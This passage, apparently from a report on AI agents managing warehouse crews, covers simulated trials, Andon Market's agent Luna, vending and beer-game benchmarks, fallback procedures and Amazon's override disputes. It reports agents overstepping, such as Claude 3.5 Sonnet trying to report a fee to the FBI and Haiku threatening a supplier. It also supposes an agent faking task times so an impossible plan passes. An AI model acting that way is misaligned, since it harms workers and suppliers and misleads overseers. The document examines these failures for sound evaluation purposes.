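The researchers used the transcripts to build a simulation of the first two shifts, also called Memphis, in which a second copy of GPT-6.1 Sol played the workers, the shops and the traffic. The agent had to deliver as many lamps as possible by the end of the second shift. GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp per trial without notes and 9.2 with a page of notes like those a previous manager might leave. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, averaged 2.2 without the notes and 4.6 with them.

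The notes explained where to buy parts, who could wire them, and that stands were scarce but worth the price. Similar notes would probably help a warehouse agent, and the supervisor's comments from silent running are a good source for them. How much they would help is less certain, because the researchers based the notes on GPT-6.1 Sol's mistakes, which may explain why they helped Opus less.

Simulations run by a language model tend to be too forgiving, which is a problem for any replay with simulated workers. In an early version of Memphis, an agent taped light strips inside tubes of card without testing the design, and every lamp worked. When the model could choose the workers' mistakes, it produced only late reports and short detours, so Ahmed and Khalil had ordinary software draw the mistakes at random, at about the rates they had counted in Cairo. A buyer shown good results with a simulated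 crew should ask how often the simulated workers misunderstood something, and where that number came from.

Single runs were also unreliable. In one version of the simulated city, Opus delivered 0, 12 and 12 lamps in three attempts, even though it had the notes each time. A tester should replay each shift several times with the same agent. This needn't be expensive, since an Opus trial cost between about $3 and $12, not counting the model that simulated the city.

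Some of the simulated failures would be familiar to a shift manager. Opus once misread the time zone and sent the workers home an hour early. In another trial it asked them to do the wiring, which the rules forbade, and they refused. Opus also turned down a worker's offer to search a district where two shops had stands. A replay should include workers who volunteer useful information, to test whether the agent acts on it.

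Ahmed and Khalil also derive a limit on how far a simulation can mislead:

|real score − simulated score| ≤ R × Σₜ E[εₜ]

R is the highest possible score. The error εₜ is the largest gap, at step *t*, between the real and the simulated probability of any outcome. E[εₜ] is its average over the situations the agent would reach in the real world. The errors add up across steps, so if the simulation is off by 1% at each of 50 steps, the two scores could differ by half of R. The researchers didn't measure the errors, so the formula provides no guarantee about their own results.

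A simulation has to be accurate in the situations that the agent's decisions lead to, but a warehouse's records cover only those that its supervisors' decisions led to. If no supervisor ever left only two people in packing, the records don't show how fast work piles up when an agent does. Records of shifts from the limited-authority stage fill such gaps, so the employer should add them to the replay set before giving the agent a larger area.

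Even after 18 rounds of development, the simulation was too pessimistic in some ways and too optimistic in others. Long rides almost always ran late, while the wiring technicians always kept their promises. The researchers have only one real attempt to compare it with, so they can't say whether an agent that scores well in Memphis would manage real people well. The simulated agents often repeated the mistakes from Cairo, including refusing stands, which is encouraging, but some of the resemblance is built in because the researchers made stands scarce to match Cairo.

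### What months of managing staff revealed

Five shifts are too few to show whether an agent will still remember in August a rule it wrote in spring. Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, has been running for longer than that. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real settings, signed a three-year lease and told an agent called Luna to open a shop, spend less than $100,000 and make a profit, according to SFist (2026). Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, and later on Claude Opus 4.8. It hired two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

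According to Luna's own account in *On Running a Real Business*, a page on Andon Market's website, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, including staff schedules, mostly without human input. It consults "the Board" when tools break or the strategy is unclear. Because this account is self-reported, it needs checking against the logs.

SFist reports that Luna failed to schedule anyone for the store's opening day, while Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, says this happened the day after opening. Local television station KTVU also reported scheduling problems and large unnecessary orders in the first two weeks, in *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. A rule checker that compared opening hours with the names on the rota would easily have caught the empty shifts. Stan adds that the staff couldn't take payments while Luna was offline,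 a problem that a planned switch-off before opening would have revealed.

Luna's handling of lateness is more instructive because the failure took months to appear. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Luna's attendance policy set a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, with possible dismissal if the lateness continued. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of its own policy. TechFeed, which summarises an article from The Decoder, says Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

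Andon Labs then intervened and told Luna to search its memory for the guidelines, and Luna recommended a formal warning, as IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* reports. Luna recommended dismissal only after a further prompt to consider whether the worker was really the right fit. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. On 14 August 2026, the company announced that, for the first time it knew of, an AI boss had fired a human, in a post quoted in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026).

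Saying that Luna "fired" the worker overstates the agent's role. A person noticed the problem, reminded Luna of the rule, and asked again after Luna answered with a formal warning. That warning may have followed the policy more faithfully than firing did, depending on how Luna had handled earlier lateness. The Star describes the lateness as routinely forgiven, whereas Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports escalating warnings and extra training. These accounts could both be partly true if Luna responded to some late arrivals and ignored others.

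Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, said a human manager would have fired the worker much earlier, and he is probably right. The company also replayed the case with other models and told The Star that the most advanced ones reached the same verdict, while weaker ones hesitated more. If the replays included the same prompts, they mainly measured how models answer a leading question. A fairer test would give the agent the attendance records and the policy without asking about the worker's suitability. The tester could then ask a leading question in each direction and check whether the answer changes.

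The shop is also good publicity for Andon Labs. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it beyond marketing. Odd failures attract as much coverage as successes, so the published anecdotes may not be typical. The shop's balance, which is less open to selective reporting, fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, according to NDTV.

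The main lesson for planning a trial is to test the agent's memory across shifts. A tester who resets the agent before each replayed shift would never see it forget a policy, so some replays should run through months of recorded shifts without a reset and include an early rule that only becomes relevant much later. Rules about people should also be stored in the personnel system or the rule checker, where they don't depend on what the language model retrieves.

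### From a small shop to a large plant

Forgetting, dependence on a model provider and ignorance of local facts would probably also occur in a plant, because they come from the agent and its connections rather than from anything specific to lamps or retail. A plant also has some advantages. The agent in Cairo had to find out what existed, who sold it and how long a ride took, while a warehouse system already has records of the stock, the tasks and roughly how long each task takes. Scanners catch many wrong items within seconds. Fortune reports that Andon Labs has had better results with simpler operations, and a packing area with six kinds of task is in some ways simpler than a shop.

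The Cairo agent's way of communicating would not work with a large crew. It sent 78 messages in three hours to two people, or 13 per worker per hour. At that rate, a plant with 300 workers would need 3,900 messages an hour, more than one every second, and no supervisor could follow them. An agent for a large crew has to use a solver and short standard instructions, so the published trials haven't tested what a plant would rely on most.

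Human mistakes also become constant. At the average rate in Cairo, forty people would make about 190 mistakes in an eight-hour shift. Warehouse work is more routine, but even a tenth of that rate would mean about 19 mistakes per shift, and each one changes the situation the agent is planning for.

Small teams have been good at catching an agent's errors. In a Stockholm café that Andon Labs also runs, the agent ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. Willison (2026) reports that the baristas put the agent's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. The baristas could see the whole café, but a packer in a plant sees only one station, where an instruction that leaves the next line short of parts may look reasonable. A mistaken rule in a plant can also reach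 three hundred people at once.

An agent's success in one area is limited evidence that it will succeed in the next. When an agent tested on packing also takes over picking, it can ease one crew's workload by adding to the other's, which it could not do in the first trial. The employer should treat each added area as a new trial, start it with replays that cover both areas together, and keep a supervisor where the areas meet for the first few weeks.

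## Keeping work going when supplies or volumes are disrupted

A disruption is a change in supply, volume, equipment or staffing that makes the current plan unworkable or wasteful. A coordinating agent can make a new plan in seconds, but it can also base that plan on an incorrect record, or change plans so often that workers spend much of their shift walking between tasks. Most tests of language-model agents under disruption are simulations in which the agent orders goods, so they provide only indirect evidence about how agents would manage staffing.

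### A truck that arrives three hours late

Suppose a site rosters twelve people from 08:00 to 16:00 to unload and put away a delivery. The job takes 12 × 8 = 96 hours of work at the standard times, which include rest. The truck doesn't arrive until 11:00, so nobody can start before then. If the agent keeps the 16:00 deadline, only 12 × 5 = 60 hours remain, and the crew would have to work at 96 / 60 = 1.6 times the standard pace.

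If a hard deadline can't be met with fixed task times, a solver would correctly report that no plan exists. But a language model told to find a plan anyway could shorten the task times until the solver accepts them, and the crew would then see the result as a target on their scanners. In the earlier lifting example, a pace only 1.5 times as fast raised the lifting index by two thirds. The agent should therefore have no way to change standard times during a shift.

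The safe options are to bring in enough people or to finish later. At the normal pace, the site needs 20 people to complete 96 person-hours of work in five hours. The original twelve would finish at 19:00.

| Truck arrives | Pace needed from 12 people to finish by 16:00 | People needed at normal pace | Finish with 12 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 1.14 | 14 | 17:00 |
| 10:00 | 1.33 | 16 | 18:00 |
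| 11:00 | 1.60 | 20 | 19:00 |
| 12:00 | 2.00 | 24 | 20:00 |

Eight more people may not be available, and twenty people at two dock doors will get in each other's way. A 19:00 finish means an eleven-hour day for anyone who came at 08:00, even if the first three hours were quiet, so the agent should offer the overtime rather than assign it, and only after a manager approves. A compromise is often better. With three extra people, the work ends at about 17:25. The crew could also stop at 16:00 and leave 36 person-hours of work for the next day, and the agent could help by working out which goods can't wait.

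These options disappear as the morning passes. If the driver calls at 08:30 to say he is stuck, the supervisor can still phone a temporary staffing firm or ask who could stay late, but by 11:00 people have made other plans. The agent should report the problem when a delay becomes likely, give a range for the arrival time, and state the deadline for using each option.

### Records that lag the floor

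An agent can also make the opposite mistake and act as if a late truck had arrived. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine with $500 in cash and a daily fee of $2. The agents ordered stock by email, and a second AI agent stood in for the person who fills the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task. But every model had runs that collapsed, usually in the same way. On the morning of the supplier's expected delivery date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and ordered a restock, although the delivery could come later that day. When the restock failed, the agent looked for an explanation. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI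 as theft. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the inventory only once, before the goods came, then accused a supplier of keeping its money and gave him one second to pay it back. Backlund and Petersson point out that a person would have waited for the arrival email or checked again later.

Those models are old, and newer ones may no longer send wild emails, but the underlying confusion persists. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had five recent models each run 20 simulated vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 days. In one run, Kimi K3 saw that the warehouse held 4,701 units in total and planned 49 allocations across seven sites. The simulator rejected all 49 because the warehouse had too little of the particular products and an order was still on its way. In a real warehouse, the plan might have sent workers to empty shelves 49 times.

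A stock total can be correct but useless for the next task if some of the goods have not arrived or been unloaded. The data should therefore record separately which goods are expected, at the gate, unloaded and counted, and this status should change only when a scan or a person confirms it. The rule checker can then block any instruction that depends on goods that have not reached the required status. When a worker reports that something is missing, the agent should ask somebody to look before it concludes why.

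### Forecasts from ordinary days

Forecasts go wrong during disruptions because the past records they rely on mostly cover normal days. NVIDIA's forecasts, mentioned earlier, had an average error of 15.8%, but the error could be much larger on the day a competitor's site burns down.

A disruption can also distort later forecasts. If a conveyor fails on Tuesday and the crew ships half of its orders, an agent that learns from shipments might mistake the low volume for low demand and roster too few people for the following Tuesday. The agents in *AutoVend* face a similar problem because they see sales but not unmet demand, so an empty shelf looks like a lack of customers. A site can avoid some of the damage by forecasting from orders received instead of orders shipped, and by having a supervisor mark disrupted days so that the forecast leaves them out. During the disruption, the agent should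 plan from the actual queue and from what drivers and suppliers report.

### A lull too short to use

Overreaction is easiest to see in a small case. Suppose the packing queue runs empty, and moving a packer to picking costs 5 minutes each way. In a lull of *L* minutes, the move gains

useful time = *L* − 10 minutes

In a 30-minute lull, the packer can pick for 20 minutes and spend the other 10 walking there and back. In a 6-minute lull, she walks for 5 minutes, picks for 1 and walks back for 5, while cartons pile up at her station for the last 5 minutes. The site loses 4 minutes of work, and she has walked for nothing. Moving her therefore saves time only if the lull lasts longer than about 10 minutes.

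A system that checks the queues every 3 minutes will detect many lulls that last less than 3 minutes. If it moves workers the first time it finds a queue empty, it may send a packer to picking and call her back before she gets there. Amazon managers have reported software that moves staff after brief slowdowns.

Nobody knows at the start how long a lull will last, but a simple waiting rule limits the loss. The agent moves a packer only after the lull has lasted as long as a round trip takes, here 10 minutes. If the lull ends sooner, waiting was the right choice. If it goes on, the site loses 10 minutes of waiting and 10 of walking, at most twice what it would have lost by moving the packer at once. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who doesn't know how often she will ski and has to decide when to stop renting and buy. With checks every 3 minutes, the agent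 can move the packer no earlier than 12 minutes after the first empty reading.

If the records show that the queue always stays empty for forty minutes after the two o'clock truck leaves, the agent can move people immediately. In unclear cases it should lean towards leaving them where they are, because a few idle minutes also let people rest and tidy up.

The newest agents still make this kind of mistake when each action has a fixed cost. In *AutoVend*, a visit to a vending machine costs 35 yuan. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sent simulated staff to a campus machine on two consecutive days. The machine had earned only 5.14 yuan of gross profit between the visits, and the second visit added four items.

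### When to replan

The waiting rule covers one kind of move, but a site also needs a policy for when the agent may recompute the whole plan. Under periodic rescheduling, the agent replans at fixed times, such as every hour. Workers know when changes may come, but if a machine breaks down just after the agent replans, it won't respond for almost an hour, and then many people may have to change places at once. Under event-driven rescheduling, the agent replans whenever a specified event occurs, such as a machine failure or a truck running more than 30 minutes late. It responds quickly, but when there are many events in one evening, the plan changes so often that the crew can't rely on what they were told ten minutes ago, a problem planners call schedule nervousness.

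Many small changes add walking time, but they also leave tasks half done, make workers lose track of their tools, and prevent them from arranging a lift home if the finishing time keeps moving. A solver's plan doesn't account for these effects unless somebody includes them. One way is to add a penalty to the objective for every person whose station differs from the current plan. In the lull example, the penalty should be 10 minutes rather than 5, because a solver that plans only the next quarter of an hour may not count the walk back.

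A frozen period, which is stricter, is a stretch of the plan that the agent may not change, whatever the gain. The right length depends on what the worker has arranged around it, and the values below are suggestions that a site should adjust.

| Part of the plan | Frozen for | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Task in hand | Until the worker finishes it | Danger |
| Station | 30 minutes after arrival | Danger, or the worker asks to move |
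| Break | The last hour before it | The worker asks to change it |
| Finishing time | The whole shift | An offer of overtime that the worker accepts |

Frozen periods have a drawback for workers too. If packing gets a sudden rush, the packers may have to handle it alone for half an hour while people in picking have little to do. A supervisor should be able to lift the freeze when this happens.

The MA-Gym results suggest planning the whole shift at the start and then replanning only when one of a short list of events occurs. Frozen periods work well with this approach. An hourly check can catch slow changes that trigger no event, such as a crew falling three minutes further behind every 15 minutes.

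### The bullwhip effect

Even sensible reactions can do harm when several planners react to each other. In a supply chain, a small change in what customers buy can cause much larger swings in orders to suppliers further up the chain, which is known as the bullwhip effect.

The standard demonstration is the beer game, a classroom exercise developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Four players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory, and each week they decide how much to order from the next stage up the supply chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. Orders and shipments take time to arrive, and players pay for both unsold stock and unfilled orders.

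Suppose customers have been buying 4 crates a week and now buy 8. The retailer keeps one week's sales in stock, so it orders 8 crates to replace what it sold and another 4 to raise its stock to the new level. The wholesaler sees orders jump from 4 to 12 and applies the same rule, ordering 12 + 8 = 20. The distributor then orders 20 + 16 = 36, and the factory makes 36 + 32 = 68. An increase of 4 crates in customer demand has raised production by 64. If customers buy 8 again the following week, the retailer orders only 8, the wholesaler 4 and the distributor nothing, so the factory makes nothing. Delays, which this example leaves out, make these swings worse because players forget about goods that are already on the way.

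No player in the example made a foolish decision. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) summarises a 2006 experiment by Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue in which sharing stock levels along the chain reduced the swings between human players but did not remove them.

### Language models play the beer game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to language-model agents and repeated the 25-week game 30 times for each set-up. They compared the agents' costs with those of more than 100 students from 12 Georgia Tech cohorts, who had played under the same conditions. In the best set-up, the agents' average cost was up to 80% lower. Without any help, agents using the small model Qwen-3 4B had costs 77% lower than the students', and those using GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower. The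 group's earlier article, *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (2025), reported a best saving of 67%.

The averages hide large differences between runs, although customers bought exactly the same amounts every time.

| Model, without help | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
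| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

Long and colleagues use the term "agent bullwhip" for variation in the agents' orders from run to run that grows towards the factory and over the weeks. It persisted even when customers bought 4 units every week, so the agents created it. Sampling 10 or 100 answers from the model and using the most common order did not help. Long and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor ordering policy, which voting repeats.

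Two measures did help. The first was a cap on spending, which prevented panic orders. For Qwen-3 4B, it cut the average cost by 22% and the cost of the worst run by 45%, although in another experiment in the same paper, a budget limit saved only 3% with this model. The researchers also set the cap at twice total customer demand, which a real firm wouldn't know in advance. The second measure was further training on simulated games. This cut the average cost from 1,585 to 952 and the cost of the worst run to 1,353, but only when the four roles learned together. When each role had its own model and learned only from its own costs, the supply chain did worse than with no training.

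*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five older models in five inventory settings, including the beer game. All five showed the bullwhip effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best on a simple one-period ordering problem but amplified swings in demand the most in the beer game, with ratios of about 19 and 29 between the variability of orders at neighbouring stages. So success on a single decision did not predict behaviour in a supply chain. The models also had more trouble with uncertain timing, the kind of uncertainty that late trucks cause, than with uncertain amounts. GPT-4o did fairly well when deliveries took a fixed time, but had the highest costs of the five when delivery times varied.

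The two studies disagree about the effect of giving agents more information. In *AIM-Bench*, telling agents about their partners reduced Qwen-2.5's two ratios from 13.8 to 4.5 and from 23.1 to 10.7, but GPT-4o began to copy its partners' orders. Long and colleagues found that sharing the current week's customer demand lowered costs for every model, while sharing stock and pipeline figures helped little and often made the swings larger. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis helped a weak model but made the stronger ones do worse than with current demand alone. Both results may be right, because the studies used different models and shared different information. Employers should test which data an agent needs, since giving it everything may make its decisions worse.

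*EnterpriseBench* (2026) uses a harsher beer game, in which demand jumps from 100 to 400 units, but the other roles follow fixed formulas. A buyer can't tell from a good score on this kind of test how several agents would affect each other.

### Noticing a problem and still responding badly

An agent may handle a disruption badly because it missed the problem or because it chose the wrong response. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) separates these two causes. In the study, agents managed orders for a simulated electronics importer over 26 weeks, with six kinds of hidden disruption, such as a congested port, a failing supplier or a closed canal. Each week the agent read noisy signs of trouble, placed an order and wrote down its reasons. Four models each played the same 50 scenarios once.

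Deb and Krishnan compared each agent with two fixed references. One was a simple rule that orders up to a set stock level and ignores all signs of trouble. The other was a program that computes the probability of each hidden problem from the same information the agent gets, then simulates about 200 possible futures and chooses the cheapest action. The score is

skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of program)

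An agent scores 0 if it does as well as the simple rule and 1 if it matches the program. The comparison slightly favours the program because it is given the true odds of each problem, while the agents get only a description in words.

Each of the four models detected 84% to 88% of the problems, usually in the week they began, but their skill scores were 0.62 for GPT-5.4, 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 5, −0.13 for Grok 4.5 and −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Two of the models would have saved money by ignoring the signs they had correctly identified, even though they were the fastest to detect problems.

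The models sometimes did too little and sometimes too much. In one scenario with a congested port, Claude Sonnet 5 had no stock for two weeks but declined to order because 104 units were in transit, even though it had diagnosed the congestion that was holding them up. The program kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared. In another scenario, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by fixing freight rates for four weeks, flying in goods and ordering 80 units, although customers bought about 20 a week and 117 were already coming. The costs continued after the canal reopened.

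On a shift, the first mistake would be like counting on six people to load the four o'clock truck when their bus is stuck in traffic. The plan should include only help that can arrive in time. The second would be like calling in a weekend crew for a rush that ends by Friday. Every emergency measure should therefore expire at a set time unless the supervisor renews it.

Simple rules also did well in *AutoVend*. Its rule-based comparison program finished with about 211,000 yuan, using textbook formulas for stock levels and weekly visits. Four of the five language models finished with between 92,000 and 148,000 yuan. Only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program, doing so in all three of its runs and averaging 309,000 yuan. The same model managed the two workers in Cairo who produced two lamps, so skill in a simulated business may not carry over to directing people.

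The language models did not reliably improve with experience. In 13 of their 15 runs, daily growth was lower late in the simulation than early on, though changes in season and stock may explain part of this. GLM-5.3-Flash requested four impossible allocations on day 163, corrected the problem, and made the same four requests again on day 168. Important corrections should be built into the data or the rule checker, as with the attendance policy at Andon Market.

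### What carries over to staffing

None of these experiments had an agent directing human workers. The only people involved were the students in the beer game and one player in *Vending-Bench*, and they competed with the software. Conclusions about crews are therefore inferences, and labor differs from stock in that an idle hour can't be saved for later. Swings on a floor should also be shorter, because a worker can cross a building in five minutes while a shipment in the beer game takes two weeks. But an agent can also react every few minutes, and workers get tired of being moved.

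The most likely parallel is an agent that fails to count workers who are already on their way. Suppose packing needs two more workers at 18:00 and the agent sends them. At 18:03 they are still walking, the queue is as long as before, and the agent sends two more. Four people arrive for a job that needed two, picking falls behind, and the agent starts to move people back. To prevent this, the agent should count a worker as part of the new station as soon as she accepts the instruction.

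When a site has separate agents for picking, packing and loading, an agent that usually gets fewer people than it requests may start asking for more than it needs. The requests are then a poor guide to where the work is. Each area should instead report its queue and deadlines, and a single solver should divide the crew. The beer game results support this design, because agents trained separately to minimise only their own costs made the whole supply chain more expensive. A limit on how many people an area can gain or lose in an hour would be the equivalent of the spending cap. All of this needs testing on a real floor.

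### When the system itself goes down

In several recent cases, firms had their ordinary business software fail completely. These systems were not language-model agents, but an agent depends on such systems to get data and send instructions.

In December 2021, a ransomware attack hit UKG, which sells the Kronos timekeeping and scheduling software, and part of its cloud service stayed offline for weeks. Employers went back to paper timesheets and spreadsheets. Some paid workers the same amount as in an earlier pay period, which left out recent overtime. In November 2024, ransomware hit Blue Yonder, one of the warehouse-software companies described earlier. Starbucks store managers had to record employees' hours by hand, and the British supermarket chain Morrisons switched to a backup process for its fresh-food warehouses. In September 2025, an attack on the Japanese brewer Asahi stopped its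 ordering and shipping systems in Japan and halted production at most of its factories there. The breweries restarted within days, but staff processed orders by hand for weeks.

In the first two cases the attackers attacked a supplier, so careful security at the employer's site would not have prevented the outage. Both outages also lasted far longer than a shift. A fallback has to work for twenty minutes, as when the model provider in the Cairo trial ran out of capacity, and for three weeks. Over three weeks, it must cover hours worked and pay as well as tasks.

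### The fallback procedure

The procedure should start automatically, because a busy supervisor may not notice that instructions have stopped. A small monitoring program, separate from the agent and preferably on a computer at the site, can detect most of the triggers. The times and numbers in the table are starting points.

| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| No signal from the agent for 5 minutes | Alarm to the supervisor; workers finish the task in hand |
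| Scan or attendance data more than 10 minutes old | The agent stops moving people and says so |
| Three plans in a row fail the rule checker | The current plan stays in force while it passes; the supervisor decides what to change |
| A count on the floor contradicts the record | The agent stops using that record until somebody has recounted |
| Signs of an intrusion, or an instruction nobody can trace | The site cuts the agent's access and switches to paper and voice |

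The crew then works from the last safe plan, the most recent one that passed the rule checker. The site should print it at the start of the shift and after every major change. The printout should list each person's location, next break and finishing time, the truck times, who holds which licence, and any limits that workers have declared, but not the reasons for them.

The supervisor should check the breaks and licences in the plan as soon as she takes over, then again every hour, because the rule checker may no longer be available. Simple rules can cover the rest: people stay in their area, finish the oldest orders first and ask before they move. This will be slower than a computed plan, so the site should decide beforehand which orders it will hold back. Otherwise, the crew will hurry to try to make up the difference.

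One named person in each area takes over from the agent, and a deputy covers when that person is on a break or with an injured worker. One manager for the whole site decides about trucks, overtime and moving people between areas. This manager needs the authority to delay a departure without asking senior staff, who may be unreachable during an attack. Everybody in the crew should know these names and recognize one agreed signal that the agent is no longer in charge, such as a lamp or an announcement. Otherwise some workers may follow the supervisor while others follow the last message on their scanners.

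When the agent restarts, messages held during the outage could all arrive at once, so the site should delete them before it reconnects the scanners. Somebody has to count the stock in the affected areas and enter the paper records, including hours and breaks. The agent should then make plans without sending them to workers until its data match conditions on the floor, and the supervisor should decide when it may give instructions again. After a security breach, the restart has to wait until security staff have checked the data and the agent's access rights.

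Supervisors need drills to stay able to assign work without the agent. One who hasn't done it for a year will be slow, and newer ones may never have done it. Every crew, including the night crew, could run part of a shift without the agent every three months, at a fairly busy hour when no truck is about to leave. The useful measurements are the number of minutes before a person gives the first clear instruction, the number of late breaks, and the number of workers who didn't know whom to ask. Staff should also try printing the plan with the network disconnected, since many printers need the network.

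## Letting supervisors and workers overrule the agent

An override is a human decision that replaces the agent's. A supervisor might cancel an instruction because she knows a dock door is jammed, and a packer might decline one because his back hurts. Overrides let a site act on facts missing from the agent's data, but some result from habit, favouritism or mistakes. An employer therefore has to decide who may overrule the agent, how, and what happens to them afterwards. Nearly all the evidence on overrides comes from older software that plans staffing, stock or prices, rather than from language-model agents.

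### Amazon's managers and the staffing software

In June and July 2026, Business Insider reported the best-documented dispute over overrides, using internal Amazon documents and Slack messages. Other outlets mostly summarise its reporting, so they don't independently confirm it.

The dispute concerns three Amazon programs. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the July report, DOPLERS calculates staffing plans, Full Facility Load Balancing recommends moving workers between areas, and Right Link Station automatically records when support staff check in. Amazon uses machine learning for such decisions, and the accounts don't mention a language model.

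Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket* reports that Amazon's Full Facility Load Balancing software recalculates where workers should be about every three minutes, using package volumes, forecasts and other data. The pilot focused on loading packages into carts and containers, where Amazon saw a lot of time lost at stations that had temporarily run out of work. Documents on the software projected savings of nearly 7 million hours and $193 million a year, and Amazon planned to introduce it at all its robotic fulfilment centres in North America during 2026. The projected savings come to about $28 an hour, which could well be the full cost of an hour of warehouse labour. If so, the projection counts saved time as hours that Amazon would stop paying for.

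Some managers ignored the recommendations because they wanted to keep more people in their own areas, either to protect their output or because they thought the work required it. They complained that the software cut staff after brief drops in volume, took workers from urgent areas and prevented managers from reassigning idle workers. Some workers couldn't receive new tasks while the systems synchronised. One manager reported that packages kept circling the building instead of going through the first time, and another doubted that the software accounted for how much workers differ in size and strength.

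Amazon then tested enforcement, in which the software limits how far managers can depart from its plan. Soon after the first test began, a manager asked for it to be switched off immediately and promised to explain later, and a product manager agreed within minutes. Amazon noted internally that some sites had put too many workers in some areas, edited time records to hide hours and exploited loopholes. It concluded that recommendations alone would not work, and made fewer manual interventions one of its measures of success for 2026. "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026", Amazon wrote in a planning document quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026).

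Amazon disputes most of this account. It told Business Insider that the premise was wrong, that it is testing the tools at a small number of US sites, and that managers still make the final staffing decisions, with better information. It said some of the quoted statements came from an early planning document that recorded isolated observations and doesn't describe the current system. It also said the Slack channel included only a few managers and existed to collect constructive criticism of the pilot. According to Drecksler (2026), in *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time*, Amazon called the savings figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models, not measured productivity. The rollout plan could still change.

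Much of Amazon's reply is plausible. The complaints came from a channel meant for criticism, so they can't show how common the problems were, and a pilot exists to find faults. But Amazon's statement that managers decide doesn't rule out a plan to restrict those decisions later, and Amazon doesn't say in the published parts of its reply that it has dropped the plan.

Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2021 that Amazon executives had told managers at a large warehouse near Seattle in the spring of 2019 to rely on AutoFlow, staffing software that updated its recommendations every 15 minutes. Managers could override it if they saw something go wrong, but they were mostly supposed to leave it alone. At first the software sent workers to new stations after modest shifts in demand, then ordered them back a couple of hours later. Evan Shobe, who ran the shipping department, said his team would have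 done better than the software, but that the company wanted it to learn from its failures. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the software did improve, but gave no figures.

This gives some support to Amazon's belief that staffing software gets better when managers hold back. But holding back also meant needless walking for workers, and the engineers might have learned just as much from managers who overrode the software and explained why. Amazon is also reducing human involvement in other planning systems. Amazon engineer Jatin Kamnani's biography in *Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics* describes the software that plans labour at the company's North American sort centres as a step towards "hands-off-the-wheel" planning.

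### Measuring accuracy without full enforcement

One argument for making managers follow an algorithm, from an internal Amazon document quoted in El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, is that nobody can meaningfully measure its accuracy otherwise. This is partly right. Suppose the software recommends moving two packers to picking, the supervisor refuses, and packing finishes on time. She may have prevented a delay, or packing might have finished on time with two fewer people. As in the advice-only stage of testing, comparing accepted recommendations with rejected ones doesn't show which is true.

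The supervisor has the same difficulty in judging the software. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan analyse it in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, using the example of a doctor who supervises a machine that recommends biopsies. If the doctor overrules a recommendation to take a biopsy, there is no tissue sample to show who was right. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* explains that even someone with no particular dislike of machines can keep overriding one, because the work situation prevents them from learning whether it decides better.

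Enforcing every software decision would show Amazon how the software performs but remove all evidence of how managers perform. If 5% of orders left late, nobody could tell whether the figure would have been 3% or 8% with managers allowed to overrule the software. The site can compare the two fairly by honouring a random share of overrides and letting the software's decision stand in the rest.

Suppose supervisors make 400 overrides in a month, and the site honours 200 at random. Over the next hour, the affected areas lose an average of 8 minutes when the site honours the override and 11 minutes when it doesn't. If the standard deviation is 15 minutes in both groups, the standard error of the difference is

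15 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 1.5 minutes

The difference of 3 minutes is twice the standard error, which is usually just enough to conclude that the overrides help. With only 100 overrides in total, the standard error would be 3 minutes, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

Moving one worker changes the queues that determine the next move, so the effects of neighbouring overrides are hard to separate. Randomising whole shifts or separate areas gives cleaner results but takes longer. The supervisor has to know immediately whether her override took effect, or she may plan around a worker who has just left. The site should honour every override that concerns safety, health or rest, because nobody should have to skip a break for a measurement.

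### What override experiments have found

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha describe such an experiment, which they ran with a US retailer of car parts. The retailer's software flagged slow-selling products for removal from each store, and its buyers rejected more than half of these choices. For 12 months, the retailer honoured the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The trial covered more than 30,000 products.

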